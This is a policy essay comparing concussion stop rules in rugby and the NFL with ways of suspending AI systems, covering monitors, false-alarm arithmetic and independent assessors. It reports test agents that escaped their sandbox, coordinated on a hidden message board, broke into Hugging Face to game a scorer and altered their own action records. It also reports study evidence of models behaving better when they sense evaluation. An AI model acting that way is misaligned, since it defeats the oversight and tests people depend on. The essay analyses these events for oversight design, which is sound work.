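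The doctors' record may also look better than it was, because the team's doctor made the final diagnosis and had also done 63 percent of the first checks. A doctor who has just taken a player out of a match may be inclined to confirm that decision.

### A sign that a sensor can measure

In 2024 World Rugby began using instrumented mouthguards to trigger its Head Injury Assessment in elite adult matches. The mouthguard measures how sharply the head moves, and if the reading passes a set level, the player must leave for an assessment. The sensor could therefore pick up blows that nobody noticed. The study by Fuller and colleagues could not count such blows because it covered only impacts that somebody had noticed.

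The sensor does not diagnose anything, and choosing what it should measure took a good deal of research. *Head Kinematics Associated with Off-Field Head Injury Assessment (HIA1) Events*, a study of English club rugby that contributed to World Rugby's decision, found that the head's peak straight-line acceleration and change in rotation speed predicted assessments in men, while its peak rotational acceleration predicted them in women. *Peak Power* compared three combined measures of severity in 540 players and found that peak power gave the most consistent results for both sexes.

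The threshold for acting on a warning sign matters as much as what is measured. *Biomechanical Profiles of Diagnosed Concussions in Rugby Union* reports 4,414 head accelerations in 34 matches, about 130 a match, recorded by mouthguards worn by 32 young players at a French academy. A threshold set near the lowest of these accelerations would take most of the players off the pitch.

*Peak Power* and the English study both compared the readings with removals for assessment, not with confirmed concussions. A measure that does well on this comparison matches the decisions of people on the touchline, which is useful, but it could also miss some of what they miss. *Peak Power* included only 58 removals.

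World Rugby chose the measure and the threshold in advance, when it could decide calmly and use data from many games. During a match, nobody has to judge whether a reading has passed the threshold.

### Two quarterbacks and the wording of the no-go list

On 10 December 2017, Houston quarterback Tom Savage took a hard tackle and left the game at once. The club's doctor and the unaffiliated consultant watched the broadcast replay and gave him a full sideline check, which he passed before returning to play. Neither doctor had seen the slow-motion replay that showed his arms in the fencing posture, because it aired only after the check had begun. ABC13 reported that he failed a second test after the next series of plays.

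The league and the players' union reviewed the case and concluded, in a joint statement on the NFLPA's website, that the medical staff had followed the protocol and that the outcome was "unacceptable". They changed the rule and punished nobody.

Under the old rule, a player who lost consciousness could not return to the game, but a doctor had to infer the loss of consciousness from stiff arms (the fencing posture) or a seizure. The new rule kept a player out if he showed the fencing posture or had a seizure on impact, even if he then passed a check. That change alone would not have kept Savage out, because the doctors had not seen the sign, so the league also placed a consultant at its headquarters to watch the broadcasts of every game.

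It was harder to write a rule for stumbling, because a bad knee can also make a player stumble. After the Savage case, a player who lost his balance had to go to the locker room for the longer examination unless doctors traced the problem to an orthopaedic injury, as Mortensen (2017) reported in *Any player exhibiting seizure or fencing symptoms is immediately out of game*. If he passed the examination, he could return to play, according to SHINE's *NFL reveals concussion protocol changes*.

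For the 2018 season, the league let the sideline doctors decide whether a player had "gross motor instability", its term for this loss of balance, after considering his history and ruling out an orthopaedic cause. Its training slides for that season are inconsistent about what should happen next. According to one slide, such a player goes to the locker room for an examination, but according to another, his game is over if the club's doctor, after consulting the independent one, decides the cause is neurological.

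The weakness of this wording became obvious on 25 September 2022, when the Miami quarterback Tua Tagovailoa fell on his back and hit his head on the ground. He grabbed his helmet, shook his head several times, took a few steps, stumbled and fell again. *Spontaneous Headshake after a Kinematic Event* proposes this head-shaking as a new sign of concussion, but no list of signs included it at the time.

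Tagovailoa told the medical staff that an earlier back injury had made him stumble. He showed no symptoms in the locker room examination, and the club's doctor cleared him after speaking with the independent consultant. According to the NFL's account of its review with the union, neither doctor examined his back during the concussion check. They relied on an examination other staff had done earlier in the game, before the fall they were trying to explain.

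The review again found that the staff had followed every step and that the result was not what the protocol's drafters had intended. It did not establish that Tagovailoa had a concussion that day. The league and the union had begun discussing the term "gross motor instability" before the review finished, according to Sports Litigation Alert's *NFL-NFLPA Issues Statement on Tua and Concussion Protocol* (2022). They replaced it with "ataxia", as MPR News reported in *The NFL and players union agreed to an updated concussion protocol* (2022).

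Doctors applying the new term still have to judge the cause, because the league's definition requires ataxia to be "caused by a neurological issue". A doctor who believed the player's back was the cause could still let him return. The more important change is that a diagnosis of ataxia by any one of the doctors involved, from the club or neutral, now ends the player's game.

A stricter rule would remove any player who stumbles after a blow to the head, whatever the explanation. It would be much easier to apply, but teams would sometimes lose a quarterback who had a sore back and no concussion.

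Doctors reviewed video of Patrick Chung, a New England defender, examined him and cleared him, but he developed concussion symptoms by half-time. The NFL called such delays "not uncommon" and found no breach. No definition of a warning sign could have identified his concussion when he was examined, so a rule can cover such cases only by requiring someone to keep watching players after they are cleared.

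### The signs before the Hugging Face break-in

The events behind OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 include both kinds of failure. Nobody was in a position to see one warning sign, and people saw another but explained it away. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems, and these models had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. Many copies of each model worked as agents on separate tasks. They were supposed to have no internet access and, in most cases, no contact with one another.

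The agents got round both restrictions and used an improvised message board to share what they found. Over several days they broke into parts of Hugging Face and of OpenAI's own research network. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Forlini (2026) summarised its findings in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

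OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests earlier:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the board. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
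- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed a shared internal service. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and testing resumed. The leaders of this response did not know about the board or understand what the agents' messages meant.
- On 19 July, another alert led to the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents with the break-in, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

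The June decision resembles the one about Tagovailoa, because in both, qualified people saw the sign and found a reason to continue. The Savage case also has a parallel, because OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with hindsight.

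A blunter rule would be to stop the test if an agent reaches the internet without permission. That rule would have stopped the tests in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, and nobody would have needed to understand the message board first. OpenAI now has such a rule for its research models, as 日本時事新聞 reported in November.

### Whether the models had crossed OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI had already published a warning sign that was supposed to halt development, its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Within days of the company's first account of the break-in, several outside experts said the models appeared to have crossed it (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the research model looked "awfully like" a match. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the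 Midas Project, pointed out that the model had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws.

Johnson also saw how OpenAI could disagree. A model can reach the threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. The flaws in this attack may not have included the most severe kind, such as those giving an attacker deep control of an operating system. The terms "many", "critical" and "well-defended" are also open to dispute. The other way to reach the threshold is to carry out a novel attack given only a general goal. This seems to fit the break-in better, but someone would still have to decide whether the strategy was novel and the target sufficiently hardened.

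OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the threshold. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that its safety bodies would consider the matter under the framework once the investigation was complete. In September it described another model as the first it had rated Critical, so it had evidently not given the research model that rating. By then it had deactivated the research model, so the rating would have made little difference. But a removal rule is meant to take effect before a diagnosis, and a threshold that can be applied only after a full investigation works like a diagnosis.

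A similar argument had taken place in February over the safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires at the lower High threshold. Safety experts said the company had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without some of them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when a model's cyber ability came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it said this model had not shown. As with the NFL's orthopaedic exception, a second condition in the rule gave the people applying it a reason not to act.

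### What changed with "cannot rule out"

OpenAI treated Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the break-in, very differently. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that staff had decided the night before that they "cannot rule out" Astra having met the Critical threshold. They relied on expert opinions and a few days of internal test results. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

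OpenAI reached a firm finding more than three weeks later, on 1 September, when it also judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. If the company had waited for this finding before acting, it would have spent those weeks working with a Critical model under weaker controls.

The threshold had the same wording in July and August. Its vague phrases gave OpenAI a reason to postpone an answer in July but favoured caution in August, when OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the danger. Other things had also changed, as the break-in had put the company under heavy scrutiny and it had new test results for Astra. Both decisions concerned models in development, so OpenAI did not have to withdraw anything from customers. Still, the Astra case suggests that a company can act on an imprecise sign if it has decided in advance what to do when in doubt.

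OpenAI has since said it is rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, most of the Critical thresholds date from 2023, when no model came close to them.

### A thousand false alarms a day

False alarms are a much bigger problem for a monitor on a deployed system, which has to examine every session, than for a test like Astra's, which examines one model. In an invented example, people start a million sessions a day with a model, and ten of those sessions are dangerous. A detector catches 90 percent of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest.

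The detector raises 9 true alarms a day. It also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of 999,990 harmless sessions, or about 1,000, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is true.

This happens because dangerous sessions are rare. In the rugby study, 40 percent of the players checked had a concussion, so doctors could wrongly remove 13 percent of the healthy players and still be right about most removals. A detector with that error rate would raise about 134,000 false alarms a day in the invented example.

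One alarm is enough reason to suspend a session. Closing all 1,009 flagged sessions would interrupt about one user in a thousand, and most of those users could start again. But if a single alarm suspended the whole model, everyone would lose access because of a signal that is wrong 99 times in 100. With an alarm every minute and a half on average, the model would hardly ever be running.

A second check helps a great deal. Suppose a slower, more expensive monitor rechecks the 1,009 flagged sessions, confirms 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the others.

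| Invented example, per day | Dangerous sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the detector | 9 | about 1,000 |
| Confirmed by the second check | about 8 | about 10 |

Nearly half of the 18 remaining alarms are now true, and a person can read that many transcripts in a day. However, the combined check misses about two of the ten dangerous sessions, while the first detector alone would have missed one. The calculation also depends on the two monitors making unrelated mistakes. If both misclassify a lesson on computer security as an attack, the second check will remove far fewer false alarms.

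OpenAI's research monitoring already works in stages like these, before staff get their 30 minutes to clear an alert, and a version of it now applies to customers. When the monitor for Astra-class models pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the model continues. In software that connects to the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Asking the user to review the action makes sense if the model has exceeded its instructions, but would be useless if the user were the attacker.

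Even 18 confirmed alarms would not justify suspending the whole model, because in this example that many occur every day. A sudden rise to 60 might justify it if the sessions looked alike, because chance would be a very poor explanation. The cause could be a group of attackers, in which case banning them might be enough, or a fault in something that all the sessions share. An outside decision-maker could suspend the shared capability first and investigate the cause afterwards.

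### Events, scores and alerts

A single event can justify suspending a whole model if it reveals a fault that every session shares, such as a tendency to break into other companies' computers without being told to. The hard part is choosing events that people can recognise without a long argument.

| Kind of sign | Nearest equivalent in sport | Judgement needed when it appears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
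| A confirmed event, such as an isolated model reaching the internet | Loss of consciousness | Little | Harm may already have begun |
| A test score above a set level | A mouthguard reading | Little, if people accept the test and the level | The test may not measure the real danger |
| A monitor's alert | A spotter's call | A lot | False alarms, and staff who explain away true ones |

Confirmed events are the closest equivalent to the no-go signs for concussion. A developer can confirm from a network log that a model made a connection, and the rule applies if the model had no permission to make it. The developer must have written the permissions down. An agent that customers are meant to give internet access would need a different sign, such as the use of a password that nobody gave it.

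Benchmark scores are less objective than they look. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new version from 20 more recent flaws. It then also relied on experts, who had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. A rule with a fixed threshold on the public test would have flagged Astra correctly, but perhaps only because the model had already seen the material. Developers could also learn to train models to score just below the threshold.

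Alerts arrive earliest and cover the widest range of cases, but someone has to interpret them. They are best suited to small suspensions that a person can quickly reverse. For larger suspensions, a rule could require a second check to confirm the alert and could name the person who must act if the check is inconclusive. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had the alert and the authority to stop the test, but no rule made stopping the default.

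### Systems that behave differently under test

A football player can pass a concussion check by hiding a headache, and an AI system may also look safer in a test than it is in use. Forlini describes something like this in the July incident. The agents had found an improper way to produce the answers the test required, and they expected its automated scorer to reject answers reached this way. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group that took part in the investigation, concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. The agents also altered the records of their own actions.

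The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had reached its answer. The agents also stated their plans openly in their written reasoning, which the investigators could read. Their position was similar to that of a concussed player who tells his teammates about his symptoms and hides them only from the doctor. Football's rule already covers that case by letting teammates report a suspected concussion.

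A model that recognised a safety test and behaved well only during it would be more worrying. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence of this. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that mattered to a task, and the rate of these actions in tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased the model's awareness of being tested, and more common when they reduced it. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

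The same doubt applies to a more recent result. After the break-in, OpenAI built traps that gave a model the opportunity to attack the surrounding computer systems when it could not solve its assigned task. In tests without the safeguards that customers' versions have, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. These results don't show whether Astra is better behaved or better at recognising a trap.

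A test can also make a model look worse than the product that uses it, without the model concealing anything. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. A regulator who relied on the test score alone might therefore suspend the product unnecessarily.

The comparison with a player is imperfect because a player knows that his head hurts and chooses to say nothing, while a model's behaviour can change with its surroundings whether or not it makes anything like that choice. The remedy for a stop rule is much the same in both cases: rely less on what the subject reports or does during an examination. The NFL has a neuropsychologist check every preseason baseline and repeats the invalid ones before the player has any contact, since a poor score when healthy would hide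 a later decline. It also uses video of the game. For a deployed AI system, the equivalent of that video is a log of what it did for real customers, kept where the system cannot change it.

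## Whether the decision-maker can be independent

A log of a system's behaviour is useful only if the person who reads it is free to act on it. The NFL calls its consultants "unaffiliated", and Anthropic's safety policy asks for a "disinterested" reviewer, but a label like this is hard to verify. It is easier to ask six narrower questions:

1. Who appoints the person?
2. Who pays?
3. Who can dismiss the person, or decline to offer more work?
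4. What may the person see?
5. What may the person order?
6. What happens if somebody overrules the person?

A decision-maker has to worry about displeasing whoever appoints, pays or can dismiss them. Whether their independence makes any difference depends on what power they have. A doctor with no ties to a club may only be able to advise, leaving the power to remove a player with a coach who has strong reasons to keep him on the field.

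### The NFL's consultants

NFL clubs have no say in which neutral doctor examines their players. Under the edition of the protocol attached to the league's collective agreement, the league's Head, Neck and Spine Committee assigns a neutral doctor to each team for each game. The league's chief medical officer and the medical director of the players' union must both approve the choice. The doctors must be qualified in a relevant specialty, such as neurology or emergency medicine, and must treat acute head injuries at least once a month.

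Joint approval is sensible because the league and the players' union have different interests, and neither can appoint a friendly doctor alone. The league sells games that people watch for their stars, though it also fears lawsuits and bad publicity, while the union represents the players who get hurt. The two reportedly share the consultants' fees, so a consultant's income does not depend on the club whose player is being examined. But the consultant is independent only of the clubs, and still depends on the league and the union for the job.

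The union used its power over that post in 2022. Within a week of the game in which Tua Tagovailoa stumbled and returned, it dismissed the consultant who had taken part in his examination, without waiting for the joint review to finish. This may have made other consultants more cautious, which is probably the better way to err. Still, a doctor lost a post over a judgement that the review found to be within the rules. If the league dismissed a consultant for removing too many stars, consultants would be under pressure to remove fewer players. Waiting for the review, or requiring both bodies to agree to a dismissal, would protect consultants from both kinds of pressure.

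The outside consultant's access has improved since the first seasons, when the consultant came to the bench only when called and the club could therefore control what the consultant saw. The later rules require the club's doctor and the consultant to take part together in every concussion evaluation. The consultant in the booth must also send a report after each game to the league's medical officers and the union's medical director, so a record exists outside the club.

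A consultant can force an examination, but unless there is a no-go sign, the club's doctor decides whether the player returns.

### The club doctor's two jobs

The doctor who makes that decision works for the club. *Neutral Doctors*, a chapter by Deubert, Cohen and Fernandez Lynch in Harvard Law School's study of the health of NFL players, contrasts neutral doctors with club doctors, whose structural conflicts of interest may hinder the care they give. A club doctor treats the player as a patient and also advises the club on whether he is fit to play. Most may handle both roles honestly, but a player who is cleared to return cannot tell whether the doctor was acting as his physician or as the club's adviser.

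The wider Harvard study proposed that doctors not chosen by the club should treat the players, while separate doctors advised the club. The league rejected this as impractical and argued that the study had not shown actual harm from the conflict of interest. The practical objection has some merit, since every club would need two sets of doctors who would have to share information. The lack of documented harm is a weaker defence, because a slightly biased decision about one player looks much the same as an honest mistake.

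For concussions, Deubert and colleagues make the simpler recommendation that a player cannot return to the game if either the club's doctor or the consultant diagnoses one. They concede that the club's doctor knows the player better and may judge him better, but they prefer to err on the side of his health. The league's later rule on ataxia partly follows this approach, but a consultant who suspects a concussion for other reasons can still be overruled.

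Deubert and colleagues, writing with injury figures up to 2015, knew of no case in which a consultant had disagreed with a club's doctor about a player's return. Perhaps the cases were clear, or the consultants deferred to the colleague with the final say, or they disagreed in private. If the league published a yearly count of disagreements, outsiders could begin to tell these explanations apart.

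The NFL does let neutral doctors decide a player's medical condition in one setting. When a club ends a player's contract and he claims that he was too injured to play, a neutral doctor examines him. The league and the union jointly approve the list of doctors, and each may remove two names a year. Neither side's doctors may talk to the neutral doctor, and the arbitrator must treat the neutral doctor's findings on the player's condition as conclusive. This procedure takes weeks, which is acceptable in a dispute about money. On the sideline, the consultant has only a few minutes and may never have met the player, so there is a stronger case for leaving the diagnosis to the club's doctor. Keeping a player off while doubt remains requires much less knowledge of him, so that argument does not extend to this decision.

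### Ontario's designated person

Ontario's designated person would fail almost any test of independence. The sport organisation appoints the person, can replace them, and pays them unless they are a volunteer. It may choose the team's own coach, who has an interest in the team winning.

Yet this person has more power to remove a player than an NFL consultant does, because no doctor has to agree. The law makes up for the lack of independence by requiring removal on suspicion, whatever the score, and by letting a clinician decide when the player can return. The code of conduct also helps, because a coach who ignores a dazed player does so in front of people who have promised to report suspected concussions.

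The protection is weakest when only the coach has noticed the sign. The law gives athletes and parents no procedure for challenging a designated person's failure to act, and it sets no penalty for that failure. A club could reduce the problem by designating somebody other than the coach. A developer's employee could safely hold the power to suspend an AI system if the warning sign were plain and visible to others, but an employee who alone saw an ambiguous sign would be in the same position as the coach.

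### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The scheme began on 16 November with four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls embedded assessors. They have different tasks:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
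- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

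OpenAI chose all four. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* has the most detailed published terms. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

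An assessor that charges no fee can still have a stake in the outcome. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, and its details are still open. If the assessor made itself unwelcome, the second assessment might never happen, without OpenAI having to dismiss anybody.

Goodfire faced a larger temptation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz takes the refusal as evidence of Goodfire's motives, though he also thinks its assignment looks much like contract work. OpenAI's rules for the scheme include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. In auditing, a cooling-off period stops an auditor from joining a client too soon after examining its accounts. This guards against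 the influence of a promised job, but a possible takeover would need a rule for the whole organisation, because its owners stand to gain even if no employee changes jobs.

Critics have concentrated on the assessors' access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees, and none could read its internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would probably discourage an employee from warning an outsider about a colleague's decision. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects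 to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The rules on publication are better than the rules on access. Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, but not of a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work an essential part of the agreement.

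Transluce accepted a more serious restriction, that it may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. An unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July, and if Transluce found the same tendency in a similar model, it could not tell the public. It could still raise the concern directly with the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, which will receive its full report.

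Under all the published terms, assessors can only report and cannot order a suspension. They are like the NFL's first spotters in 2011, who could radio the bench but could not stop play.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Under its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and aims to have outsiders review these reports. Once its models could automate research on the scale that the policy defines, at least one "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested" outsider would have to review them. For now, Anthropic makes the decisions after reviewers comment. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry would have third parties decide whether a developer's argument for safety is good enough, but Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally.

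The reviews so far differ greatly in how much the outside reviewer could see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, covers the danger of a model working against the people who use it. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. METR made small changes after the company's comments and kept its conclusions the same.

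The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They could not establish that the models were free of dangerous aims, and they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that their method would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence suggested.

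METR had much more information in November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data as well as the internal report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different dangers, so better access may not explain the sharper finding. Either way, METR was a qualified outsider and suspected that a warning sign had appeared. In football, that suspicion would have sent the player to the sideline, but METR could only publish it.

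Publication can still put pressure on a company. NPR reported that an outside assessment of how far AI had sped up Anthropic's work prompted new calls for regulation. The right to publish has also become stronger. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which private information could appear and could withdraw at any point. By November, Anthropic could remove private information, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether this affected the findings. This is an improvement, but it depends on what each company agrees to next time.

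### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the power that the assessors lack. OpenAI made promises to two state attorneys general, partly to secure its 2025 restructuring. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, and the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The business must also give the committee, by contract, an effective right to approve actions relating to safety and security.

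The committee has used this power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally asked for a delay. He said its requests for more information had delayed a model on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes this testimony and adds that Kolter recalled no pushback. OpenAI has not published when or why the committee acted.

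It is less certain whether the committee could withdraw a model that customers already use. The memorandum mentions halting a release but not withdrawing one. A broad reading of "mitigation measures" might cover withdrawal, since the committee oversees deployment as well as development. On a narrow reading, "up to and including" makes a halted release the most the committee can require, so it could not withdraw a deployed model the way a player is removed during a game. The contract between the nonprofit and the business may settle the point, but Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how it interprets the committee's scope.

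The committee is only partly independent. On safety and security matters, its members must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), he may attend every meeting of the company's board, and the company must give him the information its directors regularly get, along with anything else they receive on safety. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, which makes it harder to weaken the committee quietly.

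Most of his colleagues on the nonprofit's board also sit on the company's. In September the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as a second director without a seat on the company's board, but nine of the eleven directors still sit on both, according to the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card*. Two directors who joined both boards in July run businesses that are prominent OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain values the nonprofit's stake in the company at close to $200 billion, so even a director with no other connection to the business oversees a charity that becomes poorer if OpenAI's sales collapse. Directors' duty to ignore this when making a safety decision is a good rule, but nobody can check what a director was thinking.

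Time may be a bigger problem than money. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to support their oversight. It is also not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the agents' message board before the break-in. A committee that meets occasionally can review a scheduled release, but it is poorly placed to respond to an alert on a Saturday night unless someone on duty can act in its name.

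### Two Californian bills on outside checkers

Two California bills introduced in 2025 also addressed who should check AI developers. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest.

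In those versions, neither bill let the outsider order a suspension. A body under SB 813 could have withdrawn its certificate, which would have made it riskier for the developer to keep the system running but would not have forced it to stop. An auditor under AB 1405 could only have reported. The two ideas would work better together. If developers may choose among several certifiers, a lenient one will attract more business, and rules on auditors' conflicts of interest would limit some of the pressure to be lenient.

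### The six tests side by side

| | Appointed by | Money | Dismissal | May see | May order | If overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFL consultant | League committee, with league and union approval | Fees reportedly shared by league and union | The union dismissed one in 2022; clubs have no say | The examination and the video | An examination; a no-go sign ends the day | Explains the objection in private |
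| Ontario's designated person | Sport organisation | Sport organisation, if anyone | Sport organisation | The athlete, and what others report | Immediate removal | No procedure |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee | OpenAI can decline further work | Selected models, records and staff | Nothing; they report | Transluce can go to the safety committee and publish its objections |
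| Anthropic's outside reviewers | Anthropic | Policy asks for a disinterested party | Anthropic can choose someone else | From one internal report to extensive private data | Nothing; they report | Can publish, subject to the terms agreed |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Nonprofit's board | Nonprofit owns a large stake in OpenAI | Nonprofit's board | The chair sees what company directors see | A halt to a release; withdrawal is not mentioned | Has a contractual right of approval |

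The outsiders with the fewest financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic have no power to stop anything, and the committee that does have it depends on the company's success. This is probably because the assessors and reviewers are there by invitation, and a company would be less willing to invite someone who could switch off its product. A voluntary scheme can therefore produce good reports, but giving an outsider the power to suspend a system will almost certainly require a law or a contract that the developer cannot end at will.

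The NFL's joint list suggests one way to fill such a post. The industry and a body representing the public could each strike a few names from a list of qualified people, so that neither chose the officer alone. A levy on all large developers could pay the salary. A fixed term would protect the officer from pressure by a developer, or by a minister who wanted a particular product switched off. The federal orders of 2026 showed that such political pressure is a real danger.

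### Outsiders know less and act more slowly

A well-protected officer could still make bad decisions for lack of knowledge. The people who built a system know what normal behaviour looks like, which alerts are usually false, and what will break if they switch it off. METR's October review shows how little an outsider can conclude from documents the company wrote. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model, shortly before release, could not have caught the July break-in, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. An official outside the company would be even further removed from development than those testers.

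Apollo proposes placing outside assessors inside the company, with the same access as employees. Sports leagues did something similar when they put consultants on the sideline and spotters in a booth with the replays. Working this closely makes assessors less independent, because people who share an office for months come to like one another and see problems the same way. Rotating the assessors between companies would help, but some of the knowledge they had built up would be lost.

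The outsider's job is also less demanding in sport. A spotter only has to see a player stumble and call the bench. An outside officer could likewise suspend a capability after seeing in a log that a model had used a password nobody gave it. The developer's engineers, who know the system best, would then investigate. The officer would only need to know enough to recognise a listed sign, which is much less than METR needed to know to judge whether a model might have hidden aims.

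An independent officer would not necessarily be slower than the developer to suspend a system. OpenAI can carry out an order in seconds, but it took hours to stop a training job in September, and in June its staff saw an alert and let the tests continue. An officer with a live feed of alerts and access to the same switch would only need to be less reluctant than the engineers to use it, not faster. Without the feed, the officer would depend on the developer to report its own warning signs, and the objection about speed would be largely right.

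Separating the alarm from the judgement works so well in football partly because a mistaken alarm takes a player off for only a few minutes, whereas a mistaken suspension could cut off a hospital or a bank from a system it relies on. Keeping the stop small when the evidence is weak limits the damage, but somebody who does not understand the system may still choose the wrong unit to suspend. The developer should be able to propose a narrower stop that removes the same danger, as long as the wider one stays in force until the officer agrees.

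## What happened when outsiders stopped deployed AI systems

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce, which had no stake in Anthropic's sales, ordered the company to keep every foreign national from using two of its deployed AI systems, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours Anthropic had switched both off for all its customers. The order lasted 18 days. Regulators in California and Italy had already stopped AI systems in 2023, and together the cases give some idea of the losses a suspension causes and how a system returns to service.

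### Four days on the market

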